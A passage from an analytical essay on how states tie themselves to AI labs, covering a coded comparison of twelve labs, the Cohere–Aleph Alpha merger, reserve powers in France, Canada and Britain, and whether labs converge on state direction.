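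| Lab | Forms of tie | Unpublished weights | Research direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUMAIN (Saudi Arabia) | State ownership | State direction | State direction |
| TII (UAE) | State ownership | State direction | State direction |
| Sberbank (Russia) | State ownership | State direction | State direction |
| Apertus (Switzerland) | State ownership | None; open release | Conditional support |
| G42 (UAE) | Ruling family; minority state stake | State direction | State direction |
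| Yandex (Russia) | Regulatory pressure; special share | State veto | Company control |
| Cohere (Canada) | Minority stake; subsidised computing; purchasing | Company control, or state veto if Germany's rights cover transfers | Conditional support |
| Mistral (France) | Minority stake; purchasing; regulatory favour | Company control | Company control, with conditional support for joint defence projects |
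| Upstage (South Korea) | Subsidised computing | Company control | Conditional support |
| Sarvam AI (India) | Subsidised computing | Company control | Conditional support |
| Isomorphic Labs (Britain) | Minority stake | Foreign control | Foreign control |
| Google DeepMind (Britain) | Host partnership | Foreign control | Foreign control |

### Three codings open to dispute

France could probably stop an American company from buying Mistral, because its foreign investment law covers AI. Counting that law would change Mistral's entry for weights to state veto. The table leaves out such laws because they apply to every company in a listed industry, whatever its ties to the state. If they were included, Cohere and several others would also move to state veto, and the column would mostly compare national investment laws.

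The entries for G42 assume that Sheikh Tahnoon's family controls the company and that he runs it for the state's purposes. The evidence for family control is weak, though the UAE government's assurances to Washington suggest that the state has some power over the company. If Sheikh Tahnoon put his own business interests first, company control would be the better label.

One could also argue that the Swiss universities behind Apertus aren't really part of the state, since the law protects their researchers from ministers' orders. Apertus would then be a publicly funded project, and one would expect its support to be conditional. It meets the definition of state ownership because public institutes built it, but coding it that way makes it the only case where ownership leads to a wrong prediction about research.

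### What the form predicts

Five of the twelve labs are owned by the state or a ruling family. The state directs research at four of those five and at none of the other seven. Type of government predicts state direction exactly as well for the same labs, so this result is weaker evidence for the effect of ownership than it appears.

| | Voters can remove the government | Voters can't |
|---|---|---|
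| **State or ruling family owns the lab** | Apertus | HUMAIN, TII, Sberbank, G42 |
| **Neither owns it** | Mistral, Cohere, Upstage, Sarvam AI, Isomorphic Labs, Google DeepMind | Yandex |

Only the four labs in the upper right are under state direction. Ownership wrongly predicts state direction for Apertus, and type of government wrongly predicts it for Yandex. Two labs are too few to show which cause matters more, or whether both are needed. India's BharatGen, a government-backed model project in a country with competitive elections, would be another useful case if its ministry's instructions became public.

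The result for ownership is also partly true by definition. The table records legal rights, and ownership is the legal right to decide whatever contracts leave open. The type of government may be a better guide than ownership to whether a manager could refuse an order. Putin's order to Sberbank, for example, didn't go through a shareholders' vote.

Among the labs that no state or ruling family owns, the form predicts the end state less well. Subsidised computing leads to conditional support at both Upstage and Sarvam. A minority stake predicts almost nothing, since the outcome for research is different at each of the three labs with public shareholders. Canada can withhold payments that Cohere needs, Bpifrance has no comparable leverage over Mistral, and Alphabet controls Isomorphic whether or not Britain invests.

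Whether a lab publishes its weights depends more on its distance from the frontier than on the form of its tie to the state. A lab that trails the leaders gives away little by publishing and may gain users. State-owned TII, family-run G42, subsidised Sarvam and privately controlled Mistral have all published models, and Deutscher describes Cohere's Command models as open source too. At least nine of the twelve labs have published some weights. Who controls those weights does not depend on whether the lab is in Moscow or Zurich.

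Nearly all twelve labs depend on American chip designs, so dependence on foreign suppliers can't explain why Saudi Arabia directs its lab and France doesn't. But it does limit even an owner, who can't order, for example, a training run that needs chips Washington won't license. It can also change the form of a state's tie to its lab. G42 has considered selling a majority stake to American companies, which could help it keep its access to chips.

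### Aleph Alpha changes hands

Aleph Alpha's ties to the German state changed more than almost any other lab's, but those ties had little to do with who ran it.

Jonas Andrulis and Samuel Weinbach founded Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg in 2019, and German media presented it as the country's answer to OpenAI. In late 2023 it announced a funding round of more than $500 million from investors including Schwarz Group, the owner of Lidl, and the engineering company Bosch. The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha* says the total included research, business and licensing commitments as well as share purchases. Deutscher puts all the venture capital Aleph Alpha ever raised at about $126 million, which was very little for a company trying to compete with OpenAI. Share purchases can therefore have made up at most about a quarter of the announced total.

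At the time, the German state was Aleph Alpha's customer and its ally in the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, but had no known shareholding or veto. In September 2024 Aleph Alpha stopped competing to build ever-larger models and turned to software that lets clients use models from any maker. Andrulis argued that a purely European language model was no longer a viable business. The company continued to train models, and in October 2026 it released Kolibri, a language model for public administration and industry, according to dpa-AFX's *Aleph Alpha* (2026).

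Schwarz's influence grew after the retreat. A former head of Lidl's online business became co-chief executive in August 2025. By October Andrulis had stepped down as chief executive, and managers with close ties to Schwarz took over, according to heise online's *Upheaval at Aleph Alpha*. Schwarz Group (2026) announced in January that it also intended to buy Bosch's shares. Andrulis was still the largest shareholder then but no longer had a position in the company, according to heise online's *Schwarz Group secures more power at Aleph Alpha*.

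It is unclear how Schwarz gained so much influence with around a fifth of the shares. The Swiss newspaper NZZ reported that Schwarz had pushed Andrulis out, and he declined to comment on its role. Schwarz was also a large customer, having rolled out Aleph Alpha's tools across its own operations, according to The Logic, and that revenue may have made it harder to refuse. The German government, which had defended Aleph Alpha in Brussels, has no known part in the change of leadership.

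On 24 April 2026 Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced that they would merge. Canada and Germany had started a "Sovereign Technology Alliance" two months earlier (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). Cohere is much larger than Aleph Alpha, and its finance chief spoke of bringing Aleph Alpha into Cohere. Mukherjee and Ersen, citing the newspaper Handelsblatt, reported that Cohere's shareholders would get around 90 percent of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's around 10 percent.

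The Decoder, citing CNBC, instead reported that Aleph Alpha's shareholders would get one Cohere share for every nine they held. These are different claims. If Cohere has *c* shares and Aleph Alpha has *a*, the exchange gives Aleph Alpha's owners a tenth of the combined company only when

$$\frac{a/9}{c+a/9} = 0.1 \iff a = c$$

so both reports can be right only if the two companies had about the same number of shares. It seems more likely that one of them garbles the other.

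Schwarz committed €500 million to Cohere's next funding round as "structured financing", a term that can cover loans and special conditions as well as ordinary shares. Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026) calls the group's cloud service, STACKIT, the technical backbone of the venture. If all the money bought shares at Cohere's reported C$36 billion valuation, and Schwarz owned a fifth of Aleph Alpha, its part of the combined company would be roughly

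$$0.2 \times 0.1 \times \left(1-\frac{7}{36}\right) + \frac{0.8}{36} \approx 3.8\%$$

The bracket allows for dilution by C$7 billion of new money, and 0.8 is €500 million converted to billions of Canadian dollars. Schwarz would then own nearly as much of Cohere as Canada will if Canada pays for its full stake. Unlike Canada, Schwarz would also run the servers.

The companies signed a binding agreement on 16 September. According to *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Riehl, 2026), two of Aleph Alpha's leaders will take senior posts when the deal closes: co-chief executive Ilhan Scheer as chief operating officer and Weinbach as chief research officer. Weinbach's appointment may influence the combined lab's research more than any right the German government obtains. The companies have not published the wording of the agreement's sovereignty safeguards, so outsiders can't tell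 whether these cover model weights.

The merger doesn't appear to have closed yet. In September Cohere still needed final regulatory approvals, and Riehl expected the deal to close before the end of the year. On 26 November dpa still described the merger only as agreed. Cohere's fundraising has moved faster. A first group of investors, including Schwarz and the Canadian government, signed up on 29 October, according to Sacra.

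Germany will gain its first formal rights over a lab, through its one-euro stake, as its best-known lab, Aleph Alpha, passes to a Canadian company. Before the merger, a German company controlled Aleph Alpha. Afterwards, its models and research will be under foreign control, though Germany may have a veto. The cause was Aleph Alpha's lack of money to keep up, not the change of form. Contracts from ministries and help in Brussels didn't supply enough.

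Whether Cohere will count as sovereign in Europe is also unsettled. Europe's cloud act defines sovereignty by EU ownership and control, and nobody has tested the definition (Stan 2026, *PwC and Cohere form an enterprise AI alliance, launching first in Canada*). A strict reading would favour Schwarz's cloud over the Canadian models running on it.

### The argument that every form ends in state direction

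All of this might be temporary. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the US government would not leave the most powerful AI systems to private companies. One can extend the prediction to every state with an important lab:

1. Once a lab's models matter enough for national security, its government will want to decide who gets the weights and what the lab trains next.
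2. The government has the legal power to do this.
3. Using that power costs the government less than abstaining.

If all three are true, the seven forms are just different starting points, and every lab that becomes important enough ends up under state direction.

The claim about what governments want is more convincing for weights than for research. A government that fears hackers has a reason to care who can use a model. In June 2026, the United States cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models but left Anthropic's research plans alone. South Korea's ministry responded to the same family of models by planning to buy chips and shares, not to take over LG's lab. A government has a strong reason to direct research only if it needs a model that no company would otherwise build, such as one for weapons.

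### Reserve powers in France, Canada and Britain

Reserve powers, which a government has in law but rarely uses, differ a good deal between countries.

France has the broadest powers of the three. Since a 2023 reform, its defence code has let the cabinet requisition people, companies, goods and services by decree when there is a current or foreseeable threat to, for example, activities essential to the life of the nation. The state must pay compensation, and the measures must be proportionate. Such a decree could plausibly make Mistral hand over a copy of its weights or keep a model running for hospitals. A decree that set Mistral's research programme for three years would be much harder to justify. France also can't issue a decree merely because it wants more say over Mistral, so the lab remains under company control until there is such a threat.

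Canada's Defence Production Act doesn't clearly let the government force an unwilling company to take an order, as the US Defense Production Act does. It requires a minister to mobilise and coordinate industry for defence supplies, and lets the minister buy, make and store them. To compel a company, Canada would more likely need the Emergencies Act of 1988, which lets the cabinet control an industry and take property in an international emergency. Parliament must confirm the emergency, and courts can review it. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that the government hadn't met the Act's conditions for using it against protesters in 2022.

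Britain's National Security and Investment Act lets ministers block a purchase, attach conditions to it or undo it, but gives them no power over a lab when there is no purchase. In November 2022 they ordered the chipmaker Nexperia to sell at least 86 percent of a Welsh factory it had bought the year before. The Act doesn't cover purchases completed before November 2020, so ministers can't use it to reopen Google's purchase of DeepMind. A separate 2004 law lets ministers requisition property through emergency regulations, but these lapse after 30 days unless ministers renew them, and no government has ever made any.

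These laws mostly let a government seize things or stop deals for a limited time, but not run a lab. A determined government can get more power quickly, though. On a single Saturday in April 2025, the British parliament passed a law that let ministers direct British Steel, whose Chinese owner was preparing to shut its blast furnaces. Britain owned no shares in the company. This is probably the best evidence for the convergence argument, and it is also why the legal premise is roughly true for a company whose assets are all in the country.

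### What a government would get by taking over a lab

When officials took charge of British Steel, its furnaces were in place. A government that took over Mistral would get the weights and some computers, but the researchers could resign. France could requisition individuals as well as companies, which might keep a model running for a few weeks but wouldn't make anyone invent a better one. Andrulis left Aleph Alpha and soon announced a new start-up, and people with his skills can also find work in London or San Francisco.

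Taking over a lab can also provoke foreigners who supply it or buy from it. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law for the first time to gain the power to block or reverse decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China then restricted exports of the chips that Nexperia finishes in China. Carmakers began to run short, and the Dutch minister suspended the order in November. Most labs outside the United States and China depend on American chips, so a government that seized one against Washington's wishes could lose the chips that make the lab valuable.

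Published weights are another obstacle, though a weaker one than they seem. A state gains nothing exclusive by seizing files its rivals have already downloaded, but this applies to today's models, which mostly trail the frontier, while the convergence argument is about models that matter for security. A lab with such a model would have good commercial reasons to keep it private, and its government could forbid publication before seizing anything.

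The convergence argument applies at most to labs whose home government is also the one that wants control, so it does not cover a state that hosts a lab with a foreign parent. If Gemini became vital to security, Britain might take over an office in London, but Google would keep the weights in its own data centres and the US government would have the better claim to give it orders. If the US government did direct Google, Gemini would still be under foreign control from Britain's point of view.

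A government may also get most of what it wants from licensing, by requiring permission before a lab releases a model or sells it abroad. Suppose an uncontrolled lab has a chance *q* of causing damage *D*, licensing costs the state *k* and reduces the chance to *r*, and a takeover costs *K* and removes it. Without the option of licensing, a takeover is worthwhile if *qD* > *K*. With licensing available, it has to be worth the extra cost:

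$$rD > K-k \iff D > \frac{K-k}{r}$$

With invented values of 10 percent for *q*, 2 percent for *r*, $10 billion for *K* and $1 billion for *k*, the option of licensing raises the damage that justifies a takeover from $100 billion to $450 billion. If the stakes keep growing, they will eventually pass the higher threshold too, unless the takeover itself leaves dangers such as departing staff. In the one case where a government acted against a leading private lab in an emergency, it chose a licence requirement and withdrew it after 18 days in exchange for promises.

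### The argument that forms persist

The rival view is that states will mostly keep the ties they have, because contracts and shareholders are hard to remove. If Canada seized Cohere, it would have to replace up to C$5.4 billion due from private investors in the current funding round, and persuade investors in future start-ups that it wouldn't seize those too. It would also have to deal with Germany, which might have its own veto.

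When a state seizes a company, the investors can sue for years. In 2014 an international tribunal ordered Russia to pay former shareholders of the oil company Yukos about $50 billion, which Russia has refused to do. But a government that wants foreign capital for its next data centre has to avoid a reputation for treating investors this way. The threat of lawsuits therefore restrains Canada much more than it restrains Russia, which again makes the type of government a better guide to the end state than the form of the tie.

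So far, neither view fits the record especially well. States seem to add ties as the sums grow, without dropping the old ones. Canada began by paying for Cohere's computing, then became a customer, and is now buying shares while keeping the first two ties. South Korea wants equity in its next programme. But adding ties hasn't brought labs steadily closer to state direction. Yandex moved towards the state after 2019, while HUMAIN plans to sell shares to the public, G42 may sell a majority to Americans, and Aleph Alpha is going to a foreign company.

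The convergence argument could still be right, because hardly any lab outside the United States and China has yet built a model important enough to test it. If one does, a government that wants a veto over the weights may not need an emergency law at first. It can ask for the veto when its arrangement with the lab is next up for renewal, and a lab that still needs the money or the chips may well agree. The Korean teams' computing allocation runs out at the end of January 2027, the French armed forces' agreement with Mistral in December 2028, and Cohere's main promises to Canada in 2030.
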